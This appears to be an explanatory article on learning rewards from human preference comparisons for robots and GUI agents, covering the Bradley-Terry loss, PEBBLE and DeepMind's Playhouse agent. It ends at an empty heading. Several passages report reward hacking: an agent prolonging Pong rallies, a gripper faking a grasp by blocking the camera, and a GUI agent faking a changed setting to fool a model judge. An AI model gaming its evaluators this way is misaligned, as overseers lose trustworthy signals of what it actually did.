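# Learning rewards from human preferences for robots and GUI agents

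## Rewards, trajectories and preference comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent attempts a task many times and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for what it does. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Programmers usually write the rule that determines the reward. A good rule is hard to write for many robot and GUI tasks, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and tell which went better. Researchers can therefore train a neural network on these comparisons to produce a reward, and then use that reward to train the agent.

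Here are two example agents. One is a robot arm with a camera, and a person has told it to put a block in a drawer. The other operates a phone, and its user has asked it to turn on WiFi. The phone agent is a graphical user interface (GUI) agent, also known as a computer-use agent, which reads the screen and then clicks or types as a person would.

In both agents, a model called the policy chooses the next action from what the agent observes. The arm's policy may be a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements of the arm and gripper. On a phone, the actions are taps and keystrokes. In an example from *MAPLE* (2026), an agent that has to adjust the screen brightness finds the brightness control labelled 12 on a marked-up screen, clicks on it, and receives the changed screen as its next observation. A trajectory is the recorded sequence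 of observations and actions in one attempt, and a part of it is called a segment or clip. *RFTF* (Shu, Lin and Wang, 2025), which presents a method for fine-tuning robot policies, mentions trajectories of hundreds or thousands of actions, and *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 50 to 200 steps for a typical task on a screen.

The training algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. A policy can also learn without rewards by copying the actions in human demonstrations, which is called behaviour cloning. But this ties the policy to what the demonstrators did, and its errors compound because one mistake can lead the agent into situations that no demonstration covered. Hu and colleagues recall that if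 the policy errs at a rate ε per step, the worst-case loss over H steps grows with H²ε.

### Rewards written by hand

A hand-coded reward can be sparse or dense. A sparse reward arrives only at the end of an attempt, for example 1 if the block is in the drawer and 0 if it is not. This rule is short, but it gives the training algorithm little information. An arm that grips the block, carries it across the table and drops it on the drawer's rim scores 0, the same as an arm that never moved. In the first case, the algorithm discourages the good grip along with the bad release. This is Shu and colleagues' main complaint about sparse rewards for robots.

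A dense reward arrives at every step and gives credit for progress. Programmers wrote dense rewards for Meta-World, a widely used set of 50 simulated table-top tasks. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), they started with a reward for picking up and placing an object, with terms for reaching towards the object, grasping it and moving it to the goal, and then modified this reward for each of the other tasks. The block-and-drawer task would need much the same terms, plus one for opening the drawer.

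Someone has to choose the numbers in each term. In *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021), a robot-stacking paper, the lifting reward rises as the object's centre goes from 5.5 to 10 cm high, and the stacking reward is zero unless the upper object is within 3 cm of the lower one horizontally and within 1 cm of the right height. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), also on stacking, measures one brick's position in the coordinates of the other, because the lower brick can slide. Designers also choose the overall scale of the reward, which can change while the arm's task stays the same. In Meta-World's original pick-and-place reward, success was worth about 1,200 per step; a later rewrite set the maximum at 10. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that another group multiplied the dense reward by 0.01 because this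 helped a single policy learn many tasks.

The more serious obstacle is measuring the object positions that the reward depends on. A simulator has the exact position of every object in memory, but a real robot has only camera images. The designers of the stacking reward used it only in simulation. *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) calls Meta-World's dense rewards unrealistic for the real world for the same reason, and uses the sparse success signal in its comparisons.

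The position of things is less of a problem on a phone or a desktop, since software keeps records of its own state. For *AndroidWorld*, Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024) built 116 tasks on an emulated phone and wrote a scripted check for each, a hand-coded reward that tests the result at the end of the attempt. One task is to turn on WiFi and open a named app. The check averages two tests, whether WiFi is on and whether the app is open, so completing half the task earns 0.5. This check is one line of code, but it depends on controlled conditions that a user's own phone doesn't offer. The team fixed the version of every app, reset the clock to the same minute of October 2023 before each task, and used only apps that need no login.

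Desktop tasks can take more work to check. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses 134 different evaluation functions for 369 tasks. Some of these open a program's internal files, and the team used reverse-engineering tools to read account data in the Thunderbird mail program. The reward still comes only at the final step and covers only what the programmer thought to test. An agent that turned on WiFi but also disabled the screen lock along the way would still get the full reward from the check just described.

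Dense rewards are even harder to write for GUI agents. Hu and colleagues define the ideal reward as a test of completion plus a weighted progress term, which they call notoriously difficult to design. A screen has no obvious equivalent of the distance between gripper and block. The agent may reach the WiFi switch through the settings menu, through a search box or by swiping down from the top of the screen, and a rule that rewards steps along one route penalises the others. Distance does work for a single click. UI-AGILE, a system in their survey, gives a reward of 1 minus the ratio of the click's distance from the target to a threshold, with a floor of 0. But someone has to label the target first, and an accurate click may still be on the wrong thing.

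Each of these rules is a proxy for what people want, and training tends to exploit any gap between the two. Reward exploitation, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well under the reward but is not what people wanted. For instance, an arm rewarded for keeping its gripper near the block may hover there. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this danger to argue for learning the reward from people. For a robot that cleans a table, they wrote, a simple rule will often produce behaviour that satisfies the rule but not the person. Learned rewards can be exploited too. When the same team fitted a reward for the video game Pong only to comparisons from early in training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

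### From an ordering to a score

A preference comparison is a judgement that one trajectory, clip or moment is better than another. Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward at each step. A reward model, a network that takes an observation and an action and outputs a score, usually provides it. Training adjusts the network until its scores agree with the judgements.

What "agree" means here comes from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the scores over all the steps of clip A. The model makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between the two sums:

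P(A over B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal sums give a probability of one half, and a large gap between the sums gives a probability near 0 or 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

The training loss is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the label. With μ = 1 if the label favours A, μ = 0 if it favours B, and natural logarithms, the loss for one pair is

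loss = −μ log P(A over B) − (1 − μ) log P(B over A)

Suppose that in clip A the arm lifts the block and in clip B it knocks the block aside. Each clip has three steps. A partly trained reward model assigns 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 to the steps of A and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.0 to those of B. The sums are 2.0 and 1.0, so the predicted probability that A is preferred is σ(2.0 − 1.0) = 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if A is labeled better and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if B is. A tie can be encoded as μ = ½, which gives a loss of 0.81 here. The loss for a tie reaches its minimum of 0.69 only when the two sums are equal.

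When the label agrees with the prediction, the slope of the loss with respect to R(A) − R(B) is −0.27, so a training update widens the gap a little. When the label disagrees, the slope is +0.73, so the update narrows the gap almost three times as strongly. Because R(A) is a sum, the rewards for all three steps of A get the same training signal, and a single label is not enough to identify the lift as the step that mattered. The model can learn this only from many pairs. Views of the gripper in mid-air appear in both preferred and rejected trajectories, so their updates roughly cancel, while views of a raised block appear mostly in preferred ones, so their reward tends to rise.

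If we add 100 to both sums, the difference between 102.0 and 101.0 is still 1.0, so the probability is still 0.73 and both losses are unchanged. The same holds for any constant c, because (R(A) + c) − (R(B) + c) = R(A) − R(B). Comparisons therefore determine the differences between scores but not their absolute level. An attempt that scores 2.0 is better than one that scores 1.0, but it isn't necessarily good. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) proves a slightly stronger version in which the constant may differ between instructions. If raters only compare attempts at the same instruction, the scores cannot show whether the arm does better with drawers than with doors. Because the absolute level is arbitrary, Christiano and colleagues shift their learned rewards to a mean of zero before they train the policy.

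A constant added to the reward for every step cancels only between clips with the same number of steps. With 1 added per step, a three-step clip gains 3 and a two-step clip gains 2. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that comparisons between fragments of every length would in principle determine the reward of every possible step, including any constant added to all of them. This constant matters in practice whenever an attempt can end early, because a positive one favours an agent that takes longer to finish.

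Multiplying the rewards does change the predicted probability. Doubling the sums to 4.0 and 2.0 raises it from 0.73 to 0.88, so the share of raters who prefer A can indicate the size of the gap. This requires raters to disagree as the logistic curve predicts, and enough labels to estimate the share. Labels that never conflict give only a ranking, as Skalse and colleagues point out, and a ranking may not be enough to find the best policy when actions have uncertain results. For example, ranking success above a half-finished job, and a half-finished job above a broken drawer, does not determine whether a robot should risk breaking the drawer to try to succeed.

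Once the reward model fits the labels, it scores every step of new attempts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses those scores to train the policy. This provides a dense reward without anyone having to choose thresholds in centimetres. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected examples, without a separate reward model.

### Where the ordering comes from

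The formula is the same regardless of who or what labeled A as better than B. Zhao lists human annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and automatic verifiers as possible sources of labels. Methods with the same loss can therefore use very different evidence, and for robots and GUI agents it is useful to distinguish five sources.

One source of preferences is a person who compares two attempts. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the person watches two clips of one or two seconds and picks the better one, declares a tie, or declines to judge. Pairs the person declines to judge are left out of the data. People can take account of things that no programmer foresaw. For example, if two attempts both succeed in turning on WiFi, a person can mark down the one that wandered through six unrelated menus. However, every pair takes some human time, and people make mistakes.

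A person can also watch a recording of a single attempt and mark when the agent moved closer to the goal or further from it. Each pair then compares two moments from that recording. For example, a frame just after the gripper closes on the block ranks above a frame just before. One viewing yields many pairs, and unlike a judgment of the whole attempt, they show when the agent made progress.

Frames from a successful demonstration can be ranked by time, without a judge. If someone has put the block in the drawer, one can assume that every later frame of the recording is nearer to completion than every earlier frame, so a recording of 100 frames contains 4,950 ordered pairs. In RFTF, Shu and colleagues use this ordering to train what they call a value model, which scores how far a state has come towards completing the task. They borrow the pairwise loss from work on human preferences, but people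 only performed the demonstrations and did not compare states. The assumed ordering is wrong wherever the demonstrator fumbled and had to go back.

Recorded success or failure also gives an ordering, since any successful attempt at a task can rank above any failed one. The record may come from a scripted check or from the operator who resets the robot after each try. Using these records takes little extra work where they already exist, but they are coarse. An arm that drops the block on the rim and an arm that never moves both count as failures, and the record alone gives no way to rank them.

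Finally, the judge can be a machine, typically a large model that assesses screenshots or video. For GUI agents, Rawles and colleagues describe a trade-off between human judges, who scale poorly, and language-model judges, which are not fully reliable. *MAPLE* calls the latter fragile. Hu and colleagues consider them useful when a task is too ambiguous for a fixed rule, but warn that a policy in training can exploit the judge's errors. For example, a GUI agent might learn to produce a screen that suggests a setting has changed, whether or not it has.

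## Atari and simulated robots: learning from pairs of short clips

Before 2017, researchers had used human comparisons to train agents only on small problems. In the closest earlier experiments, people compared whole trajectories of agents with four degrees of freedom. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind switched to short clips and deep neural networks, which let them train simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and agents that play Atari games from the screen image. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for people to watch and score, so people judged less than 1% of it and a reward model scored the rest.

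### Acting, comparing and refitting

The method runs three processes at the same time, and none waits for the others. In the first, the policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to increase the predicted reward. In the second, software cuts pairs of clips from the recorded trajectories and sends them to a person, who picks the better clip. The third refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far, and the refitted model scores the policy's next steps.

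The comparisons have to continue during training because the policy keeps reaching new situations. A simulated walker that can only fall over at first will later take steps, and people then need to compare clips of it walking. The team collected a quarter of the robot comparisons from an untrained policy and the rest at a falling rate, which had halved by two million timesteps. Because the reward changes during training, they used policy gradient methods, which update the policy from its own recent experience.

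Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm provided most of the human labels. They were instructed to "select the one in which better things happen" and to judge only what the clip showed. Before labelling Atari clips, they played the game for five minutes. For each robot, the team listed priorities, such as that the centre of the one-legged Hopper should move to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. These priorities are close to what the benchmark's own reward measures, so the benchmark experiments mostly tested whether comparisons can convey a goal that someone has already written down.

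The team also removed hints that would have let an agent learn the goal without labels. In the standard robot tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls, so the agent can learn something about falling even without a reward. The team replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn. On Atari, they covered the score with a black rectangle.

### Choosing which pairs to show

The team trained an ensemble, or group, of three reward models. Each learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. The policy's reward was the average of the three models' normalised outputs.

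The software also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to show people. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it would show, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and kept the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance. For example, if the three models predict a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance that a person will prefer clip A, a label for this pair will contradict at least one of them. If all three predict 0.9, the variance is zero, and a label will probably only confirm their prediction.

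On some tasks, choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement did worse than choosing them at random. The labels in this comparison came from a program, so the explanation can't be that people found the selected pairs hard to judge. Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be. The reward models may disagree about an odd posture that the policy will soon abandon, and settling that disagreement may have no effect on what the policy learns. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues went back to random pairs after finding no benefit from the ensemble.

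### Comparison with the hand-coded rewards

The robot experiments used eight tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, from balancing a pendulum to running on four legs. The team trained some agents on the benchmark's hand-coded reward, some on human comparisons, and some on synthetic comparisons, in which a program always picked the clip with the higher total hand-coded reward. The team then evaluated all agents on the hand-coded reward.

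With 700 labels, agents trained on the learned reward did nearly as well on all eight tasks as agents trained on the hand-coded one, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the hand-coded reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task.

That last result is surprising, since the program's labels contained no information beyond the hand-coded reward. The team suggests that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning it gave credit earlier. A reward model tends to give a positive score to anything that usually comes just before high reward, so the agent gets credit for getting into a good position as well as for what it does there. The published version of the paper adds two less interesting possibilities, a change in the relative scale of the rewards and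 the use of a training term that encourages varied actions.

On the four-legged Ant, training with human labels worked clearly better than training with synthetic ones. Part of this advantage came from the contractors' instructions, which were to prefer an upright ant and only then consider its speed. An upright ant is in a position to learn to run, so this preference guided the training. The hand-coded reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was simpler and less useful.

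Seven Atari games were tested. With synthetic labels, agents in BeamRider and Pong matched or came close to agents trained on the game score, even with only 3,300 labels. In Seaquest and Qbert they got near that level more slowly, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never reached it. The team also collected 5,500 human labels per game. On most games these did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels did worse because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other, and worked at an uneven pace that concentrated too many labels in some stages of training.

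Human labels had their main success in Enduro, a racing game. The game rewards overtaking, but an agent that starts with random actions hardly ever overtakes, so it rarely receives a reward. The contractors tended to prefer any clip in which the agent made progress towards passing a car, so their labels rewarded partial progress too. The agent trained on these labels did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score.

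In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks. With human labels, the agent never learned to clear the first level. The paper attributes this to short Qbert clips being confusing and hard to evaluate. This is plausible, because synthetic labels worked on the same game with clips of the same length, and the program that produced them only had to add up the points in 1.7 seconds of play. DeepMind's post about the project, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), is blunter than the paper, saying that the system failed to work at all in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout.

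Every human-label curve comes from a single training run, while the synthetic curves average five runs on the robots and three on Atari. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs, so the successes on Ant and Enduro and the failure on Qbert may partly be luck. One of the researchers gave the labels for two of the robots, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short.

### The cost of labels, and a backflip

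The contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so an experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The team estimated that 5,000 labels would take about 5 hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Computing for one Atari run cost about $25. At these prices, reducing the number of labels much further would have had little benefit unless computing also became cheaper.

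Much of this saving in human time comes from using short clips. The team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work on whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time.

The researchers also taught behaviours that the benchmarks had no reward for. The best known is a backflip by the Hopper robot. One researcher compared 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy needed about 70 hours of simulated experience, which ran much faster than real time.

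For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. Their formula multiplies the speed of the backward roll by the sum of 1 and three weighted terms, one of which is 0.3 times the robot's height. The robot trained on it does flip, but the researchers found the flip much less elegant than the one learned from human preferences. The comparison covers only one task, and the people who built the method judged it without a numerical measure of a good flip.

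Agents learned two other behaviours in the same way. With 800 comparisons, the two-legged Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it.

### When the labels stop early

The team then ran ablations with synthetic labels, removing one part of the method at a time to see which parts mattered. In one ablation, labelling stopped after the start of training, which produced the endless Pong rallies mentioned earlier.

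A reward model is reliable only for the kinds of behaviour its labels cover. Early in training, a Pong policy loses most points, so the labelled clips show many missed balls and hardly any scoring. The reward model can learn from them that missing is bad, but it learns little about the value of winning a point. If labelling then stops, the policy may improve until it returns every ball, producing rallies unlike anything in the labelled clips. Leike and colleagues explain that the reward model can overestimate the value of these rallies, in which case the policy learns to keep them going. If labelling had continued, someone could have compared a long rally with a winning shot and corrected the estimate.

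Continued labelling doesn't help if the rater can't see the problem. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but put its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp the object. The raters preferred these clips, and the reward model learned to score them highly. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

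Another ablation tested whether comparisons are a good form of feedback by replacing them with scores. The program gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Although the totals contain more information than comparisons, this worked much worse on the robots, probably because the totals vary widely in size and are hard to fit. With comparisons, the model only has to predict which total is larger. On Atari, where the team reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither form of feedback was consistently better.

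### PEBBLE and the effort to use fewer labels

The policy gradient methods of 2017 use each piece of experience briefly, then discard it. Training therefore takes a long time, and the person has to keep labelling throughout. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) wanted to use an off-policy algorithm, which stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. But the stored steps carry rewards from older versions of the reward model. An early version may have given a high reward to a motion that the current version scores low, and the policy would learn from both rewards.

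All the stored experience can be rescored each time the reward model changes, which takes some computing but no human time. Rescoring significantly improved performance on a four-legged walking task.

PEBBLE also trains the policy to explore before collecting any labels. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and comparing two clips of twitching gives the reward model very little information. The reward in this phase is the logarithm of the distance between the robot's current state and its k-th nearest neighbour among the states it has already visited, so the robot gets more reward for reaching new states. After 10,000 steps, the first clips the person sees show a wider range of movement.

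Most of the PEBBLE experiments used a program as the judge. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons on three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE matched the same algorithm trained on the hand-coded reward. A reimplementation of the 2017 method fell short of its own algorithm trained on the hand-coded reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. PEBBLE also matched the hand-coded reward on six Meta-World tasks with a robot arm, but it needed many more comparisons: 2,500 to 10,000 for simpler tasks such as closing a drawer or pressing a button, and 25,000 to 50,000 for opening a drawer or sweeping an object into a hole. At 4 seconds each, 50,000 comparisons would take a person about 56 hours.

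In the experiments with human labels, the researchers compared one-second clips themselves, spending at most an hour on each behaviour. They taught a Hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, while the 2017 team used 900. Both teams judged their flips by eye, so these numbers don't measure the improvement precisely. The result with a two-legged Walker is more telling. The Walker had earned the maximum hand-coded reward by walking on one leg, and the researchers used 200 human comparisons to teach it to walk on both.

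*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), by members of the same group, tested both methods more systematically. It gave the 2017 method the same exploration phase as PEBBLE, but PEBBLE still did better in most environments, with the largest gains on the robot arm. Both methods often did poorly when the simulated judge gave wrong answers.

Later researchers have mostly worked on choosing better pairs or replacing some of the labels. A pair can look informative for the reward model and still be of little use to the policy, so QPA, a 2024 method described in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), chooses pairs that show behaviour close to what the current policy does. *SENIOR* (2025) selects clips with clearly different motion and encourages the robot to explore unfamiliar states that people are likely to prefer. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings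 for Preference-Based RL* (2026) combines cheap judgements from a pretrained vision-language model with a smaller number of more accurate labels, and reports cutting annotation cost by 50 to 80% on several robot-arm tasks.

Label counts from different papers are hard to compare, because some methods need fewer labels by drawing on other data. *UBP2* (2026) notes that one earlier method starts from human demonstrations and another from a reward model trained on similar tasks. Label counts also don't show how long each label takes. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) therefore measures feedback in minutes. Comparisons took longer per query than sparse labels, but after 20 minutes of feedback the methods that used comparisons performed considerably better.

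Few of the labels in this research come from people. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most work on human preferences in robotics still gets its labels from a program with access to the hand-coded reward, because human labels cost too much. These experiments measure how many comparisons a method needs to recover a known reward, but they can't show how well it works when people hesitate, disagree or misread a clip.

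### Why one second is enough for running but not for a phone

The length of the clips was a compromise. The 2017 team found that with single frames of the robots instead of clips, they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same result. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame, and raters took longer to judge them, roughly in proportion to their length. Making clips shorter than one or two seconds saved almost no time, since raters needed a moment to understand any scene.

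Clips of this length work well for running. One second of a running robot shows its speed and posture, which is most of what a rater needs to know. The next second looks much the same, and a robot that runs well in every second has run well overall. The reward model can also score each step from the current observation and action alone.

A one-second clip of a phone agent might show a single tap. If the tap opens the network settings, it is progress if the user asked for WiFi and a mistake if the user asked for a darker screen, so the rater needs to know the instruction. The rater also needs to know what happened earlier, because returning to the home screen could be a sensible recovery or the third pointless detour. The Atari raters were told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, but a rater who did this for a GUI agent would often be unable to judge the action.

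The reward models that Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017 took as input one observation and action for the robots, or the last four frames for Atari, with no instruction. They note that when a single observation doesn't reveal the whole situation, the reward may have to depend on everything the agent has seen so far. Each reward model also served only one task, so the 700 labels covered only one robot doing one task, while a GUI agent may get a new instruction every time someone uses it.

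Raters could instead read the instruction and then compare whole attempts, but this would take much longer than comparing short clips. If a pair of attempts with 50 to 200 steps each took two minutes to judge, 5,000 labels would take about 167 hours instead of 5. The reward model would also have more difficulty learning which tap made one attempt better than the other.

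## DeepMind's Playhouse agent: human marks of progress within one episode

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team learned a reward from human judgements of an agent's progress. The agent followed instructions and answered questions in a simulated 3D house. As with a phone agent, a rater couldn't judge it without knowing the instruction and what the agent had done so far.

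The house, called the Playhouse, has rooms such as a bedroom, a pantry and a living room, with furniture and toys arranged differently every time. Two players share it for five minutes. The instructor, always a person in the main experiments, types requests in everyday language, such as to build a tower of books or to say how many candles there are. The other player, a person or the agent, carries out the requests and can type replies.

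The team had no hand-coded reward for these requests. To score a request to put a cup down nearby, a program would have to recognise every way of phrasing the request and decide what counts as near.

The team had already trained a fairly capable agent by behaviour cloning, using recordings of people playing together. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes that agent and leaves learning from rewards for later. Cloning copies human mistakes along with human skill, as *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) had pointed out, but it gave the raters behaviour they could judge. According to Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), an agent without this stage moves randomly and talks nonsense, so people can hardly interact with it.

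### Marking moments instead of comparing episodes

Two open-ended episodes rarely have enough in common to compare. In one, the instructor might ask the agent to put yellow fruit in a row, and in the other, to say what colour a rack is. To pick the better episode, a rater would have to weigh a neat row of fruit against a correct answer.

The team considered giving the agent two tries at the same instruction from the same starting layout. A simulator can restore the layout, but with a real robot someone has to put every object back. Long exchanges also diverge even when they start from the same layout. If the agent drops a cup in one attempt, the instructor's next request may be about the cup.

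Raters therefore judged moments within a single episode. They browsed a recording from the agent's viewpoint, with the dialogue alongside, and clicked wherever the agent made progress towards the instructed goal or moved away from it. In the guidelines' example, the goal was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf. Picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf counted as progress, while picking up something else, wandering into another room and knocking objects over counted as regress. Raters also marked what the agent said, giving positive marks to correct answers and relevant questions, such as which of two balls the instructor meant.

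Raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. By comparison, Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human labels for each Atari game. The marked episodes add up to about 30,000 hours of recording, though raters could skip through them. Most episodes had only one rater, so there was usually no second rater to catch a mistake.

Some recordings showed the agent playing with an instructor. In others, two people played together, which gave long stretches of good behaviour. In still others, a second person watched the agent play with the instructor and took over when it failed, so the recording contained both the mistake and its correction.

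### From marks to a score

A positive mark means the rater prefers the moment after it to the moment before, and a negative mark means the reverse. The reward model, a network U, takes all the images and dialogue up to a given moment and outputs one score for the episode so far. Unlike the 2017 reward models, U has a memory, so its score can depend on the instruction and on whether the agent has already picked up the duck.

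Take an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂ from the same episode. The loss for this pair depends on the marks between them:

only positive marks: loss = −log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁))

only negative marks: loss = −log σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂))

no marks: loss = C × (U(t₂) − U(t₁))²

Training ignores pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them. The team calls this the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model, after the economists' term for choices between outcomes at different times. The first two lines are the loss that Christiano and colleagues used for clips, but they compare the scores of two moments instead of the summed rewards of two clips. The third line penalizes changes in the score where raters marked nothing, and the constant C sets the strength of that penalty.

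In one recording, the instructor asked the agent to put a tissue roll in the bathtub. Suppose the agent picks up the roll, which gets a positive mark, and then drops it on the floor, which gets a negative one. The loss trains the score to rise at the pick-up and fall at the drop. Training skips pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them, such as one before the pick-up and one after the drop. The marks therefore don't show directly whether a dropped roll is better or worse than one the agent never touched.

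The loss equation in the paper's main text is misprinted, but the pseudocode in the appendix has the standard negative-log form given above. The printed equation has no minus sign, and it subtracts the preferred moment's score from the other one. Minimising it would still raise the preferred score, but training would push hardest on the pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and the loss would have no lower limit. For example, when the preferred moment already scores 1.0 higher, the slope of the printed loss with respect to that gap is −0.73, compared with −0.27 for the standard loss.

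The reward for each step is the change in the score:

r = U(next) − U(now)

For example, if the score rises from 0.2 to 1.2 when the agent picks up the roll, falls to 0.5 when the agent drops it, and reaches 2.0 when the roll is in the bathtub, the rewards are +1.0, −0.7 and +1.5. They add up to 1.8, the difference between the last score and the first. An agent that repeatedly picks up and drops the roll gains nothing overall if each drop lowers the score as much as the pick-up raised it.

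Taking differences also cancels the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, so it can't act as a bonus for longer attempts.

### Artificial mistakes

A reward model trained only on the recordings might learn to reward picking things up, whatever the instructor asked for, so the team created extra examples of wrong behaviour. For each episode, a program had a 0.33 probability of either swapping the instruction with one from another episode or replacing the agent's words with an unrelated utterance. For example, if the agent lifts a duck but the new instruction is to count the candles, the lifting should no longer be rewarded.

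No person judged these examples. They were treated as mismatches because a random instruction almost never matched the behaviour. A swap could occasionally produce a match, for instance when both instructions were to lift the same toy.

The trained model gave sensible rewards on recordings it hadn't seen. When an instructor asked for a row of yellow fruit, the reward rose as the agent picked up and placed a yellow fruit and fell when it took a red one. When the team replaced correct answers to a question with wrong ones, the rewards became negative, though less so for plausible answers than for incoherent ones.

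The team also tried a reward model that predicted the marks directly. At each step it estimated the chance of a positive mark, a negative mark or no mark, and a mark drawn from these probabilities became the reward. An agent trained this way did better than the cloned agent but significantly worse than one trained on score differences.

### Practising with recorded instructors

The agent needed far more practice than live instructors could provide, so the team replayed recordings of instructors. The software restored the original layout of the house and repeated the instructor's actions and words step by step, while the agent acted freely. The reward model scored what the agent did. Training started from the cloned agent and kept the cloning loss alongside the new reward, so the agent continued to learn from human play.

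A recorded instructor can't react to the agent, so if the agent asks which ball to put in the box, it gets no answer unless the original player happened to ask the same question at the same point. The guidelines told raters to reward such questions, but the agent couldn't practise using the answer. It could also only practise on instructions that someone had already given.

In a further experiment, the team trained a second agent to imitate human instructors and used it in place of the recordings. Agents that practised with it did as well in live play with people as those that practised with the recordings, but worse on a set of deliberately hard instructions. The team suspected that the hard instructions accounted for the difference, which is supported by the fact that the agents did not do worse on an easier set.

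### Results with live instructors

In the main test, people gave the trained agent instructions and questions in real time and reported whether it had succeeded. It succeeded in 89% of interactions, significantly more often than the cloned agent, and took less time. Its success rate was 93% of the rate for human players in the same role according to the results text, but 92% according to the summary near the start and a figure caption. These figures imply that human players succeeded about 96 or 97% of the time.

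Live scores are biased because instructors tend to give somewhat easier requests to less capable agents, as the same team described in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022). If that happened here, the cloned agent got easier requests than the trained one, and the trained agent got easier requests than the human players. The learned reward would then have improved the agent more than the scores indicate, but the trained agent would also be further from human performance.

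A more controlled test used 162 recorded scenarios, drawn from episodes in which instructors had tried to find requests the agent would struggle with. The software replayed each scenario up to a fixed point, then the agent took over. Each agent made ten attempts per scenario, and people rated the recordings. The agent trained on human marks again did significantly better than the cloned one. It also beat a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters, so a larger network alone would not have produced the gain.

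The improvements were larger for instructions that required movement than for questions. The paper does not establish why, but suggests borrowing ideas from work on training chatbots with human feedback.

### Two rounds of tower building

As in the 2017 experiments, the reward model needs new labels as the policy changes. The team tested repeated labelling on tower-building tasks. In the first round, instructors asked the cloned agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes and chose the objects or the place themselves. Raters marked these episodes, and the team used them to train a reward model and a new agent. In the second round, the new agent played another 66,000 episodes. The team added the marks from these episodes to the earlier ones and trained again.

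Google DeepMind reports that the cloned agent built the requested tower in 28% of attempts, the first-round agent in 57% and the second-round agent in 72%. Human players succeeded in 61%.

The human figure is an average, and people can score higher. On an earlier set of Playhouse scenarios, average annotators scored about 73%, while experts came close to 100%. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* attributes the average annotators' shortfall partly to trouble with the controls and misread instructions, and partly to strict or mistaken ratings. The second round also more than doubled the amount of tower data, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the gain came from marking the newer agent's behaviour and how much came from having more marks.

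### Short-sighted marks

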